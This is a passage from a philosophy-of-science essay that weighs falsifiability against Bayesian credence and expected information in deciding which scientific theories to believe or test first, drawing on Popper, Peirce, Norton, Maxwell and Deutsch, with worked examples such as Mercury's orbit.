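where P(x | e) is the probability of x given e. The odds after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable x made the result than y did. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor.

Imagine a test with 100 possible outcomes. A sharp hypothesis implies that outcome 37 is certain, while under a vague one each outcome has a probability of 0.01. Before the test, we consider the two hypotheses equally probable, so the odds are 1:1. If outcome 37 occurs, the odds become 100:1 in favor of the sharp hypothesis, because that outcome was 100 times as probable under it. If any other outcome occurs, the sharp hypothesis is false.

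The sharp hypothesis's advantage depends largely on the equal priors. Suppose instead that it is one of 100 sharp hypotheses, each predicting a different outcome, and that we have no reason to favour any of them. If we give the whole group a prior of 0.5 and the vague hypothesis the other 0.5, the hypothesis that predicts 37 starts at only 0.005, so its odds against the vague hypothesis are 1:100. When 37 occurs, the Bayes factor is still 100, but it raises the odds only to 1:1. The other 99 sharp hypotheses are false, and the remaining one now has the 0.5 probability that the whole group had before the test. The group has gained nothing on the vague hypothesis, because one of its members was certain to predict the outcome.

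The chance that a test will greatly raise the sharp hypothesis's probability is also no reason to believe it in advance. In the version with equal priors, the probability of 37 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. If 37 occurs, the probability of the sharp hypothesis rises to about 0.99, and if it doesn't, it falls to zero. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the prior of 0.5.

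*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice Jeffreys Already Did It* illustrates the same effect with dice of 6, 12 and 60 sides. Someone rolls one of them out of sight and reports a 5. All three dice can produce a 5, but the six-sided die has the fewest other possible results, so its probability of a 5 is highest, at 1/6 compared with 1/12 and 1/60. The report therefore favours the six-sided die by 2 to 1 over the twelve-sided one and by 10 to 1 over the sixty-sided one.

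Statisticians call this a Bayesian Ockham's razor, after the maxim that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. *Occam's razor Bayes theorem* (2011) connects it directly with falsifiability. A straight line is easier to refute than a cubic curve, and when both fit the data, the straight line gains more credibility because its prediction was bolder. Unlike Jeffreys's rule about simple laws, the razor doesn't require the straight line to have a higher prior.

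The physicist David MacKay, in remarks that appear in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), recommends adding "Occam factors" to log-likelihoods. Roughly, we multiply how well a hypothesis fits the data at its best setting by the fraction of its possible settings that fit that well. (With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition.) We could treat the vague hypothesis in the example as having 100 settings, one for each outcome. At its best setting it predicts 37 with certainty, but only one setting in 100 does so. The fit is 1 and the Occam factor is 1/100, so the product is 0.01, as before.

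### Pundits, coins and the orbit of Mercury

William Jefferys's example of stock-market pundits, which Vignero and Wenmackers borrow, shows how evidence bears on predictions that are not all-or-nothing. The first two pundits predict the same value for the index, but the first pundit's prediction has a standard deviation of 2 percent and the second's has one of 20 percent. If both predictions are bell curves and the index lands exactly on the predicted value, the Bayes factor favours the first pundit by 10 to 1. This advantage shrinks as the error grows and disappears at an error of about 4.3 percent. At an error of 10 percent, the Bayes factor favours the second pundit by more than 20,000 to 1. The third pundit's claim that the market will fluctuate gains almost no support when it comes true, since nearly everyone already expected it.

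Jefferys observes that we would want to look more closely at the first pundit even if the prediction were only approximately right. Vignero and Wenmackers point out that the probabilities after the test may give us no reason to. If the first pundit had ruled out everything beyond a narrow interval and the index landed just outside it, the prediction would have a probability of zero. But it might still be much closer to the truth than the second pundit's, and it might be worth looking for an improved version.

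A hypothesis with a low prior probability can still become credible by passing risky tests, but it has to pass more of them. Jefferys and Berger imagine a friend, known as a prankster, who tosses a coin that may have two heads. A single tail would refute the two-headed hypothesis, and each head doubles the odds in its favour. If we trusted the friend more, we might start by giving the hypothesis one chance in 1,000. Ten heads in a row would then raise the odds to 1,024:999, slightly better than even.

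Their most detailed example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves forward by about 5,599 arc-seconds per century as seen from the earth. The slow shift in the direction of the earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for another 531, which leaves about 43 that Newton's theory did not explain. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet called Vulcan, a ring of matter near the sun, and a slightly flattened sun. Simon Newcomb suggested that the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation might not be exactly 2. Each proposal had a quantity that its author could adjust to fit almost any unexplained advance. Einstein's general relativity had no such quantity and predicted an additional advance of 42.9 arc-seconds per century.

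Jefferys and Berger represent the adjustable Newtonian theories by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 50 arc-seconds. The value measured in the 1920s was 41.6 arc-seconds. Both Einstein's theory and the Newtonian ones could accommodate this value, but the Bayes factor favours Einstein's by 28.6 to 1.

The factor depends on the width we choose for that curve, but even the width most favourable to the Newtonian side lowers it only to about 28. Making the curve ten times as wide raises it to about 200. To lower the factor further, a critic would have to move the centre of the curve. A Newtonian theory with its exponent set to yield 41.6 arc-seconds would fit the measurement at least as well as Einstein's theory did, but its author would have needed to know the measurement first.

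### Theories built to fit known results

Many people think such a theory deserves less credit than one that predicted the result. The measurement could not have refuted it, because its author would have set the exponent differently if the measurement had been different.

John Maynard Keynes disagreed. He thought that what matters is the number of instances and the analogy between them. In a passage that Popper quotes, he wrote that if a guess happens to precede the evidence, this "adds nothing whatever to its value". Popper calls this view consistent but says it makes one wonder why anyone should generalise at all.

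Bayes's theorem seems to support Keynes, since it contains no term for when someone thought of a hypothesis. In the example with 100 outcomes, suppose that a theorist sees 37 occur and only then proposes that it had to. Her hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, just as if she had announced it the day before. But she would have named 52 if 52 had occurred, so she should give her hypothesis a prior of 0.005, and the final odds between it and the vague hypothesis should be 1:1. Someone who guessed 37 in advance, with no better grounds, would have the same prior and the same final odds.

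Whether the prediction came before the result can still matter indirectly. A theorist who has seen the result can easily forget the 99 hypotheses she would otherwise have proposed and treat the one that fits as though its prior had been 0.5. Announcing a prediction beforehand prevents this. A successful forecast may also be a sign that the forecaster had good grounds unknown to us, in which case 0.005 was too low. A theorist who had already seen the result could match it without such grounds. Both points concern the prior, so they are compatible with Keynes's view that only the logical relation between hypothesis and data determines how much the data support the hypothesis.

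Measuring support by a rise in probability is also difficult when the evidence was known before the theory. Astronomers had known about the advance in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein finished general relativity. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) discusses the statistician Joseph Kadane's position that an event has a probability of 1 once someone has observed it. If that is right, the advance had a probability of 1 whichever theory was true, so it could not raise the probability of general relativity. Yet physicists regard it as some of the best early evidence for the theory.

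One possible solution is to ask how probable the advance would have seemed to someone who did not know about it. The calculation for Mercury has to be read this way, since nobody who knew the measured value would spread the Newtonian prediction over hundreds of arc-seconds. But there may be no definite answer to what someone unaware of the advance would have believed.

The example also suggests that what matters is whether a theory's author used a result in building the theory, rather than whether the result was already known. Einstein knew the figure, but he did not set any quantity in his theory to match it, so the theory could have given the wrong answer. Similarly, anyone who now proposes an explanation of why networks generalise probably knows from the random-label experiment that networks can fit random labels. Agreement with that result makes the explanation only slightly more credible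 if its author added a clause to secure it, and rather more credible if the agreement follows from assumptions made for other reasons.

### Norton's objection

In all these calculations, falsifiability affects credence only through the evidence. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks we should look at the evidence directly. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, Norton (2025) argues that good science differs from bad in its inductive support, or how strongly the evidence supports it. He does not require this support to be expressed as a number. In his view, the conservation of energy has very strong support, even though trying to state its probability would be futile.

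Norton's main target is the demarcation criterion, but his examples also apply to the preference rule. In the nineteenth century Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason published books claiming that the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre. On Gleason's map the southern tips of Africa and South America are much farther apart than on a globe, so any sailor who crossed between them could test the claim. Dowsers, who say they can find underground water with a stick, also make testable predictions, and in 1986 a German ministry funded a trial with 500 of them. Many possible observations would contradict either doctrine, but Norton considers both worthless because the evidence was against them from the start.

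A Popperian can reply that the rule never favoured the flat-earth theory, because it compares untested theories, other things being equal, and sailors had contradicted that theory long before Gleason drew his map. Popper also holds that a theory that has failed a well-tested experiment cannot later regain its standing, so on his view a theory must be unrefuted as well as falsifiable.

The reply works less well for a new claim. Suppose a dowser claims that hazel rods dip only over water at a depth of exactly 40 metres. This is untested and more precise than most claims about dowsing. A geologist would still think it almost certainly false, because other dowsing claims have failed and no known force could move the rod. Judging the new claim by those failures requires induction. The Popperian could say instead that the claim conflicts with well-corroborated physics, but general relativity did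 too when Einstein proposed it, and Popper admired it for its boldness.

Norton recalls two older criticisms on the same point. Hans Reichenbach argued that scientists choosing a new conjecture from a huge range of possibilities pick the more promising ones, and that judging promise is already induction. Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon argued that corroboration records only a theory's past performance, so it gives no rational support to predictions about the future.

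Popper would answer that nobody has justified induction. If we call a theory probable, we need a principle that justifies inferring the future from the past. If we then call that principle probable, we need another to support it, and so on without end. Norton replies that the problem arises only if we expect universal, formal rules of induction like those of deductive logic. In his account, particular facts about a subject justify the inferences that scientists make in it. This may not end the regress, since scientists also need some reason to accept those facts.

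Even if Popper is right that induction has no justification, that would not justify believing the more falsifiable theory more. It would be no more credible than its rival, because no untested theory would be credible at all. Popper could accept this, since he never recommended bold theories as likely to be true. But an engineer who must rely on one of two untested formulas for the load a bridge can carry needs to know which is more likely to be right, and she can't learn that by comparing how falsifiable they are.

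## Preferring as choosing what to test first

If the bridge does not have to open yet, the engineer can decide which of the two formulas to test first. A formula may deserve an early test even if she doubts it is true, so its lower probability no longer rules it out. Popper mostly had this kind of preference in mind. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he writes that the theorist chooses the hypothesis "most worthy of further critical discussion (rather than of acceptance)".

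### Judging a theory's potential

In the same chapter Popper argues that we can know, before any test, that one theory would be better than another if it passed certain tests. Newton's theory, for instance, implied that planets deviate slightly from Kepler's orbits. An astronomer could see, before looking for these deviations, that Newton's theory would be an advance on Kepler's laws if they were found. Popper calls his standard for such comparisons the criterion of "relative potential satisfactoriness", and theories with more empirical content rank higher by it.

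The idea predates 1962. In 1934, Popper recommended that scientists compare a new theory with existing ones to find out whether it would be an advance if it survived its tests.

Popper needs a further argument to show that a theory's potential is a reason to test it first. A lottery ticket with a bigger prize would also be worth more if it won, but that alone doesn't make it the better ticket to buy.

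### From content to learning

His reasons are spread over several pages, but they amount to roughly this:

1. Science aims at informative truth about its problems, and not at truth alone.
2. The more a theory forbids, the more ways there are to discover that it is wrong, if it is.
3. We learn by discovering our errors.
4. So scientists who want to learn should test theories that forbid more before theories that forbid less.

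The claim about informative truth is hard to dispute. Popper points out that nobody faced with a difficult physics problem recites the multiplication table, although every line of it is true. A judge who asks a witness for the whole truth wants whatever bears on the case, not irrelevant truisms. On this view, a theory gets no credit for being informative about matters nobody is investigating.

That a theory with more content can go wrong in more ways follows almost from the definition of content. When one hypothesis entails another, a scientist who starts with the bolder one passes up no chance of finding an error. (Whether anyone can make the necessary observations is another matter.)

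But a theory can have many possible refutations without the next experiment being likely to produce one. Popper therefore also advises scientists to start with the predictions most likely to fail, judging by their background knowledge, which is everything they take for granted during the test. This explains why repeating an old test soon becomes pointless. Once its result is part of the background knowledge, hardly anyone expects a different one.

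The argument depends most on the claim that we learn from error. Popper's favourite example is Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater's 1924 theory that atomic processes conserve energy only on average. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger soon tested it by scattering X-rays off electrons. They found that the scattered ray and the recoiling electron tend to appear together, as they should if each event conserves energy. This refuted the theory, but physicists had learned something about individual events that they might not otherwise have thought to check. Popper thinks that history should record our gratitude to the theory.

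We learn almost nothing from other refutations. A trial would almost certainly refute the dowser's claim about hazel rods, but a geologist would learn little from it because she already expected the claim to fail. How much we learn from refuting a theory seems to depend on how seriously we took it beforehand.

Popper requires that scientists reasonably often produce theories that pass severe tests. If every new theory failed its first test, he writes, we would soon be "bewildered and helpless", with no clue about which part of each theory to blame. I think this weakens his case for choosing theories by content alone. If science needs some successes, scientists have a reason to favour theories with a fair chance of succeeding, and they cannot identify those theories by their degree of falsifiability. Popper answers that success also takes luck. That is true, but scientists can still consider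 how likely each theory is to succeed.

### The economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Popper credits with the advice to test the riskiest predictions first, treated the choice of what to test as a problem in economics. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he complains that a great many hypotheses are proposed, while testing each one takes a lot of time, energy and money that could have produced other ideas. He concludes that economy would override all other considerations if there were any, but that there are none, because putting a hypothesis forward for testing "commits us to nothing".

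Peirce had worked on the problem of what to test first since the 1870s. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes his short note of 1879 as the first known application of modern economic techniques to such questions. It appeared less than a decade after Carl Menger and Stanley Jevons had introduced marginal analysis, which compares what one more unit of effort would add in each possible use. A scientist who thinks this way switches to another hypothesis as soon as the next hour of work would teach her more there, even if she has not exhausted the best one.

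Peirce weighed the resources a test requires, what we would gain from it, and how plausible the hypothesis is to begin with. He was willing to test an unlikely hypothesis first if the test required very little, since rejecting it would leave fewer hypotheses to consider. On this approach, how much a hypothesis rules out matters only to the extent that it increases the gain from a test or reduces the resources required.

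In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan drew the distinction that underlies this discussion, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it means spending time developing and testing it. A physicist can reasonably pursue one theory while accepting its rival. Laudan wanted scientists to accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, and thought it reasonable to pursue the one that has lately been solving them fastest. Unlike Popper's, his standard for pursuit depends on a theory's record of solving problems, and a new theory has only a short record.

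More recent work has gone back to Peirce. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, argues that we should judge how scientists generate and select hypotheses by whether the hypotheses are worth pursuing. He develops this in decision-theoretic models, which compare options by their expected consequences. *Rationally warranted promise* treats the theoretical virtues we can reasonably expect a hypothesis to have, such as explanatory power, coherence and simplicity, as benefits, and those we can expect it to lack as costs. It leaves the trade-off to knowledgeable and skilled assessors. A hypothesis that forbids a lot may do well by this standard, since it often explains a lot, but an assessor could still put a less falsifiable one first because it fits better with the rest of physics.

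### How much a test can be expected to teach

We can measure one part of the gain, which is how much a test should reduce our uncertainty about a hypothesis. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.5 also has one bit of uncertainty, while one with a probability of 0.01 has only 0.08 bits, because we are already nearly sure it is false. The expected information of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

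Suppose that a hypothesis has a prior probability p and predicts a result with certainty, and that the result has a probability q if the hypothesis is false. The expected information is then

I = h(p + (1 − p)q) − (1 − p)h(q)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty about something that has a probability of x.

If p and q are both 0.5, the predicted result has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If it occurs, the probability of the hypothesis rises to two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. If it does not occur, the hypothesis is false and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the test should remove about 0.31 bits of the original one bit.

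The table compares this with a sharper prediction and with a sharp prediction from an implausible hypothesis.

| Prior p | Probability q of the result if the hypothesis is false | Chance of a refutation | Probability of the hypothesis if it passes | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.76 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.03 bits |

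With equal priors, testing the sharper prediction yields more than twice the expected information. A false hypothesis is less likely to pass the test, and a hypothesis that does pass becomes much more credible. So if two hypotheses are equally plausible and equally easy to test, we should first test the one with the sharper prediction, which is roughly what Popper recommends.

In the last row, the test has an 89 percent chance of refuting the hypothesis but is expected to yield almost no information. No test of that hypothesis, however sharp, can be expected to yield more than 0.08 bits. If q stays at 0.1, the sharp hypothesis needs a prior of at least about 0.11 for testing it to be as informative as testing the vaguer one in the first row.

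Differences in testing time can also reverse the order. If testing the sharp hypothesis with the prior of 0.5 takes ten days and testing the vague one takes two, the vague one yields about 0.16 bits a day and the sharp one 0.08. The measure also leaves out importance, so finding out whether a new paint dries within an hour may yield as many bits as finding out whether atoms conserve energy.

The degree of falsifiability is also different from q, which belongs to a single prediction. A theory that forbids a lot also makes many predictions that everyone expects to come true. General relativity implies that a dropped apple will fall, but nobody would learn anything by checking. A theory with more content does offer more opportunities to find a prediction with a low q.

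A Popperian might refuse to assign a number to p, since Popper does not think scientists should ask how probable a theory is. But calling a prediction risky requires judging how probable a counterexample is, given background knowledge. It seems arbitrary to use that knowledge to judge the prediction but not the theory.

### When one hypothesis entails the other

When Popper's subclass relation can rank two hypotheses, one entails the other, and the hypothesis that entails the other almost always has the lower prior. Their priors are therefore rarely equal, so the condition "other things equal" rarely holds.

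If a test can settle each hypothesis conclusively, q is zero and the expected information depends only on the prior. It is highest at 0.5. The researcher who gave a probability of 0.6 to the program never matching the random labels, and 0.9 to the cautious hypothesis about its speed, could expect 0.97 bits about the first and 0.47 about the second. In that case the bold hypothesis is the better one to test. If the researcher had given them 0.05 and 0.5 instead, the cautious one would have been better. (As it happened, there was no need to choose, because one training run could answer both questions.)

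In the game of twenty questions, the more falsifiable hypothesis can be a much worse one to test first. Suppose the other player is thinking of one of a million equally probable objects, half of them man-made. "It is the Eiffel Tower" entails "it is man-made" and rules out far more. But asking whether it is the Eiffel Tower yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, while asking whether it is man-made yields one bit. Peirce used this game to recommend breaking a hypothesis into parts and testing only one at a time.

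Popper can reasonably reply that players of twenty questions know what kinds of things the answer could be, whereas scientists often don't. He stresses that the most interesting experiments are ones nobody would have thought of without a theory to suggest them. If a bold theory leads someone to look where no one has looked before, the results may answer questions no one had thought to ask, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. This is a good reason to think up bold theories and work out what they predict, but it is less clearly a reason to test them in order of boldness once there are several to choose from.

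### Theories of how people decide

Psychologists have tried judging theories this way before testing them. Glöckner and Betsch (2011), in *The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making*, complain that theories in their field coexist because many rule out too little for the evidence to contradict them. They assess the main kinds of theory by universality and precision, the two sources of content in Popper's orbit laws.

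They compare, for example, two theories of how people choose between gambles. In the simplest theory, people always choose the gamble with the highest expected value, which is its average payoff over many plays. In a simplified version of the priority heuristic, people choose the gamble with the better worst outcome. The heuristic applies only to pairs of gambles whose expected values are not too far apart and where neither gamble is plainly better, so the expected-value theory is more universal. If we add that people become more confident as the difference in expected value grows, the expected-value theory also becomes more precise, because a psychologist can then refute it by measuring confidence as well as by recording choices.

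The table summarises the verdicts of Glöckner and Betsch on four classes of theory.

| Class of theory | Example | Universality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal outcome theories, which predict only choices or judgements | Expected utility theory | High | Intermediate to high, if researchers fix the parameters or measure them separately |
| Theories with a single rule of thumb | Priority heuristic | Sometimes low | Potentially high, but zero if the claim is only that some people use the rule |
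| Theories with several rules of thumb | Adaptive toolbox | Potentially higher than with a single rule | Low without clear criteria for which rule people use when, and zero if researchers can always add another rule |
| Universal process theories, which describe the mental steps behind many kinds of behaviour | Parallel constraint satisfaction | High | Potentially very high, but lower with many parameters that are hard to measure |

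The zeros are the most useful part of the assessment. Like the claim about the golden planet, "some decision makers may sometimes use strategy X" rules nothing out, and one person who uses the strategy is enough to verify it. Glöckner and Betsch suggest claiming instead that more than half of people use the strategy under stated conditions, though even a threshold of 1 percent would rule something out.

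They also show that a theory with adjustable parameters need not be vague. Suppose a theory divides people into risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse types, with a different utility curve for each. If researchers assign the types after seeing the choices, the theory can fit many more patterns of choices than one with a single curve. If they first measure each person's attitude to risk with a separate questionnaire, the theory rules out as much as the simpler one.

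Glöckner and Betsch say that scientists should disregard a new theory without testing it if an existing one is both more universal and more precise. I think this is a mistake. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is more universal than "all planets move in ellipses that are not circles", and also more precise by Popper's reckoning, but the planets do move very nearly in such ellipses. An astronomer who followed the advice would have rejected the better theory. It would have been reasonable to test the circular theory first, provided that the elliptical one remained a candidate.

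The review's best evidence that bold theories advance research is the history of expected utility theory, which the psychologist Ward Edwards introduced to his colleagues in 1954. Its axioms rule out many patterns of choice. People turned out to violate the axioms, and the violations soon became standard textbook material. But economists already took the theory seriously, so it was a bold theory with a respectable prior, which the calculation also favours. Glöckner and Betsch do not compare the pace of research under theories with more and less content, so their review is better evidence that psychologists can apply the rule than that applying it speeds up discovery.

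They expect resistance because individual researchers find vague theories easier to defend, even though the field as a whole would gain from precise ones. They propose that journals require authors to list the propositions that make up a theory, word them so that they exclude some states of the world, and say which observations would count as a fundamental violation.

Some psychologists object that Popper's ideas are out of date, in particular because he had trouble with probabilistic evidence. Glöckner and Betsch answer that this objection is about how to evaluate a theory after the data are in, and they are happy to use Bayesian methods for that. They add that no data can count against a theory that forbids nothing, whatever method we use. That is right, but it only supports requiring a theory to forbid something. It does not show that, of two theories that meet this requirement, the one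 that forbids more should be tested first.

Another objection is that much good work in the field consists of showing that some effect exists. They agree that such findings are valuable, especially when an established theory forbids the effect. They object only to using the word "theory" for the bare claim that an effect exists.

A third criticism concerns their own work on parallel constraint satisfaction models, which they helped to develop and place in the fourth class. They cite a 2010 comment in which Julian Marewski questioned how precise their approach was, and they concede that parameters which are hard to measure can make such models less precise. Researchers who agree on the standard may therefore still disagree about how much a particular theory forbids.

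### Acting before the results are in

Advice about what to test first does little to help someone who must act before the results arrive. Suppose the bridge has to open tomorrow. The engineer gives one formula a probability of 0.35. It predicts exactly how far a loaded beam will bend, a result that would have a probability of 0.1 if the formula were false. She gives its rival a probability of 0.6, but the rival predicts only a result that would have a probability of 0.5 even if the rival were false. Testing the precise formula would yield an expected 0.67 bits of information, and testing the vague one 0.32. If the tests cost the same, she should test the precise formula first, but if she cannot test either, she has more reason to rely on the vague one.

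The objection is correct, but it limits the rule rather than refuting it. Popper himself says that if the old theory has not been refuted, we have no reason to regard the new one as better until some of its new predictions have succeeded. If the new theory fails, we have no reason to give up the old one for it.

Testing a hypothesis sometimes requires acting on it. Peirce's remark that a hypothesis on trial commits us to nothing is true of some physics experiments, but a doctor who tests a new drug has to give it to patients. The decision to test must then take into account the harm the drug may do to them and the chance that it works. *Risk and Values in Science* argues from Peirce's economics that such values bear both on the decision to test a hypothesis and on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. A doctor who would test an improbable hypothesis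 on cells in a dish may rightly refuse to test it on patients, even if it is highly falsifiable.

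## Content gained by adding arbitrary claims

The rule of preferring the more falsifiable hypothesis can mislead even a scientist who only has to decide what to test first. For example, adding the claim that all comets move in squares to the law that all planets move in ellipses produces a hypothesis that forbids everything the law forbids, and also every non-square path for a comet. If nobody has tested either hypothesis, the rule favours the combined one, even though nobody has any reason to expect comets to move in squares.

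The tacking problem arises for any theory and any testable claim, as long as the theory neither implies nor contradicts the claim. Popper could reply that content matters only if it bears on the problem under discussion. That would exclude a guess about the number of leaves on a tree in Vienna, but it may not exclude an arbitrary claim about comets added to a theory of planetary orbits, since an astronomer who studies those orbits is probably interested in comets too.

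We can also make a theory more precise without learning anything. Suppose a researcher expects a program to take between one and ten times as long to match random labels as correct ones. If she replaces that range with "3.7 times", her hypothesis rules out far more results, although she has no more reason to expect 3.7 than 3.6 or 5.2.

Other arbitrary theories forbid neither more nor less than a sensible one. Compare the law that copper expands when heated with the law that copper expands when heated until the end of next year and contracts when heated after that. Philosophers call the second kind of law gerrymandered. A single observation could refute either law, so they have the same dimension, and the subclass relation does not rank them because each has falsifiers that the other lacks. Until the end of next year they will also have passed the same tests, so neither falsifiability nor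 corroboration favours the ordinary law, even though plumbers who fit copper pipes this winter rely on it to hold after that date.

All these theories are still falsifiable in Popper's sense. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) treats falsifiability as "a purely logical affair" and requires only one potential falsifier.

Anyone willing to use prior probabilities has an easy answer. If the researcher gives her range a probability of 0.8 and considers all 90 values in it equally likely (to the nearest tenth), the guess of 3.7 has a probability of about 0.009. Finding out whether the range is right would yield 0.72 bits of information, compared with only 0.07 for the guess. Square orbits and copper that changes its behaviour on a particular date would also do badly, because their prior probabilities are low. But Popper doesn't want scientists to choose theories by their probability,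 so he needs a different answer.

### Maxwell's objection

In *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* (1972), the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell points out that we can always increase a theory's content by adding postulates that scientists can test separately. The enlarged theory may explain less well because it needs more independent postulates. Physicists strongly prefer theories with few postulates, but a theory with more postulates and the same content is just as falsifiable, so falsifiability can't be the reason for their preference.

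The aim of getting closer to the truth can't justify preferring simpler theories unless we assume something about the world. If the world is extremely complicated, physicists who keep choosing simpler theories will move further from the truth.

Popper's comparison of methodological rules with the rules of chess does not help. If doing science just means following Popper's rules, Popper need not defend them, but we have no reason to value the theories that survive. If scientists follow the rules to find errors or approach the truth, Popper has to explain why these rules would serve that purpose better than others.

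Maxwell imagines two conflicting research programmes. One has stagnated, and its supporters keep adding auxiliary assumptions to save its central theory. The other has more content and keeps producing striking predictions that come true. Under Popper's rules, we should prefer the successful programme. But perhaps we live in a universe where programmes of this sort lead us deeper into error, while the stagnant one contains some truth. Most people would dismiss this possibility because successful programmes have usually turned out to be on the right track. Popper can't use that argument because it is inductive, and he rejects induction.

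Even a refutation involves an assumption about the world. Suppose that for a year one piece of copper fails to expand when heated, and then it behaves normally again. Physicists could keep the law that copper expands when heated and set the episode aside as something they do not understand. In Maxwell's view, to give up the law they must assume that the episode was lawful, so that a future theory could explain it. This assumption covers more than that piece of copper, and no observation of the piece can establish it.

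A Popperian could answer that the rules of method are also conjectures, open to criticism like any others. Maxwell replies that Popper gives us no grounds for preferring one conjecture about the rules to another. Maxwell believes that something like Popper's rules offers the best hope of detecting errors, but he objects that Popper cannot explain why.

### Popper's demand for a unifying idea

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper asks for more than content. He requires a new theory to be independently testable, which means having testable consequences beyond the facts it was designed to explain. He also wants it to "proceed from some simple, new, and powerful unifying idea" (quoted by Maxwell).

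Requiring independent testability rules out ad hoc hypotheses, but it doesn't solve the tacking problem. The claim about comets and the claim that copper will start to contract each add a new test. An arbitrary addition can meet the requirement because it concerns something the original theory left open.

A stricter version might work better if it required that some predictions follow only from the parts of the theory taken together. For example, we can predict where Mars will be next month by combining Newton's laws of motion with his law of gravitation and the planet's present position and velocity, but we can't do so with either the laws of motion or the law of gravitation alone. The claims about ellipses and squares yield no such joint prediction about any one body. This version excludes a good deal of tacking, though a critic could invent an arbitrary claim that interacts with the theory.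 It doesn't exclude the gerrymandered law, which we can combine with other laws of physics just as we combine the ordinary one.

The requirement must also allow additions that scientists make for good reasons. Maxwell borrows an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Newtonian astronomers began with a crude model in which the planets were points, the sun stood still, the planets did not attract one another and there were no tides. They later replaced these assumptions one at a time. The changes made the theory more complicated, but they were not arbitrary, because each of the original assumptions contradicted Newton's laws.

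Popper's demand for a simple, unifying idea would exclude the square orbits and probably the copper law too. Newton's idea of gravity connects falling apples with planets, while nothing connects elliptical orbits for planets with square ones for comets. But it is unclear what Popper means by "simple", since he had earlier equated simplicity with falsifiability. If he still means that, the demand adds nothing, because the tacked theory is more falsifiable. Otherwise, falsifiability is not all that matters, which Maxwell takes him to be conceding. Maxwell adds that Popper did not think the requirement could be formulated very clearly.

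### Assuming that the world is simple

Maxwell's solution is to propose a different aim for science, *explanatory* truth. He regards explanation as an end in itself, which needn't be justified by its contribution to falsifiability. Roughly, a theory explains more the more it predicts and the fewer independent postulates it needs. This aim gives scientists a reason to reject the square orbits, which add a postulate for every new prediction.

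The search for explanatory truths can succeed only if the world has a simple underlying structure. Maxwell admits that we have no reason to believe it does, but argues that scientists risk nothing by assuming so, because if the assumption is false, they will not find explanatory truths whatever they assume. The assumption would be risky only for someone who wanted the truth whether or not it explained anything.

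This argument is ingenious, but it seems to treat simplicity as all or nothing. The world might be simple in some respects and messy in others, as planetary motion turned out to be much simpler than the weather. Assuming simplicity everywhere could then do some harm, because it might lead someone to reject a correct but complicated theory of the weather, and perhaps miss simpler explanations that depended on it.

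Counting postulates is also difficult because the count depends on which words we use. We could coin the word "zellipse" for a path that is an ellipse when a planet follows it and a square when a comet does. "All planets and comets move in zellipses" is then a single postulate. The word is obviously contrived, but explaining why requires some idea of which words pick out real similarities, and we can't get that from counting postulates. Maxwell acknowledges that simplicity and explanatory power are notoriously difficult to define.

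Maxwell considers the objection that his argument would justify any project at all. Scientologists, for instance, could also say they are pursuing an aim without any assurance of success. He answers that only the enormous apparent success of physics entitles us to consider its aims more rational. This is sensible, but using past success to choose what to do next is hard to distinguish from the induction that Popper wanted to avoid.

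### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposes instead that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, illustrates this with Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that the seasons result from the acts of the goddess Demeter and a marriage contract between her daughter and Hades. We could replace Demeter with another god, or the marriage contract with another agreement, and the story would explain the seasons equally well.

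The myth may even be falsifiable. If Demeter's sadness is supposed to cause winter everywhere at once, a traveller who finds summer in the southern hemisphere during the northern winter has refuted it. But a storyteller could change the details to fit, because the explanation never depended on them.

Deutsch's test handles all the examples so far. We can change the comets' squares to triangles without affecting what the theory implies about planets. We can change 3.7 to 3.6, or move the date on which copper starts to contract to the year after next. In each case the new version fits everything we know as well as the old one.

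Habaraduwa connects being hard to vary with precision, arguing that nobody can easily alter a precisely defined conjecture to fit contrary evidence. The guess of 3.7 suggests otherwise, because it is extremely precise, yet if the measured value were 5.2, the researcher could change the guess to 5.2. Precision makes a hypothesis easy to refute, but it does not stop its author from replacing it with another that is equally precise and arbitrary.

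We usually need background knowledge to tell whether an explanation is hard to vary. The date in the gerrymandered copper law looks arbitrary partly because physicists explain expansion by the motion of atoms, an explanation that does not depend on the date. Someone who knew only that copper had expanded when heated in the past could describe the ordinary law as the version in which the date is "never". Deutsch's test can favour "never" only by relying on other explanations we already accept, so it is more useful in a mature science than in a field with few accepted explanations.

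### Experts who are paid for their theories

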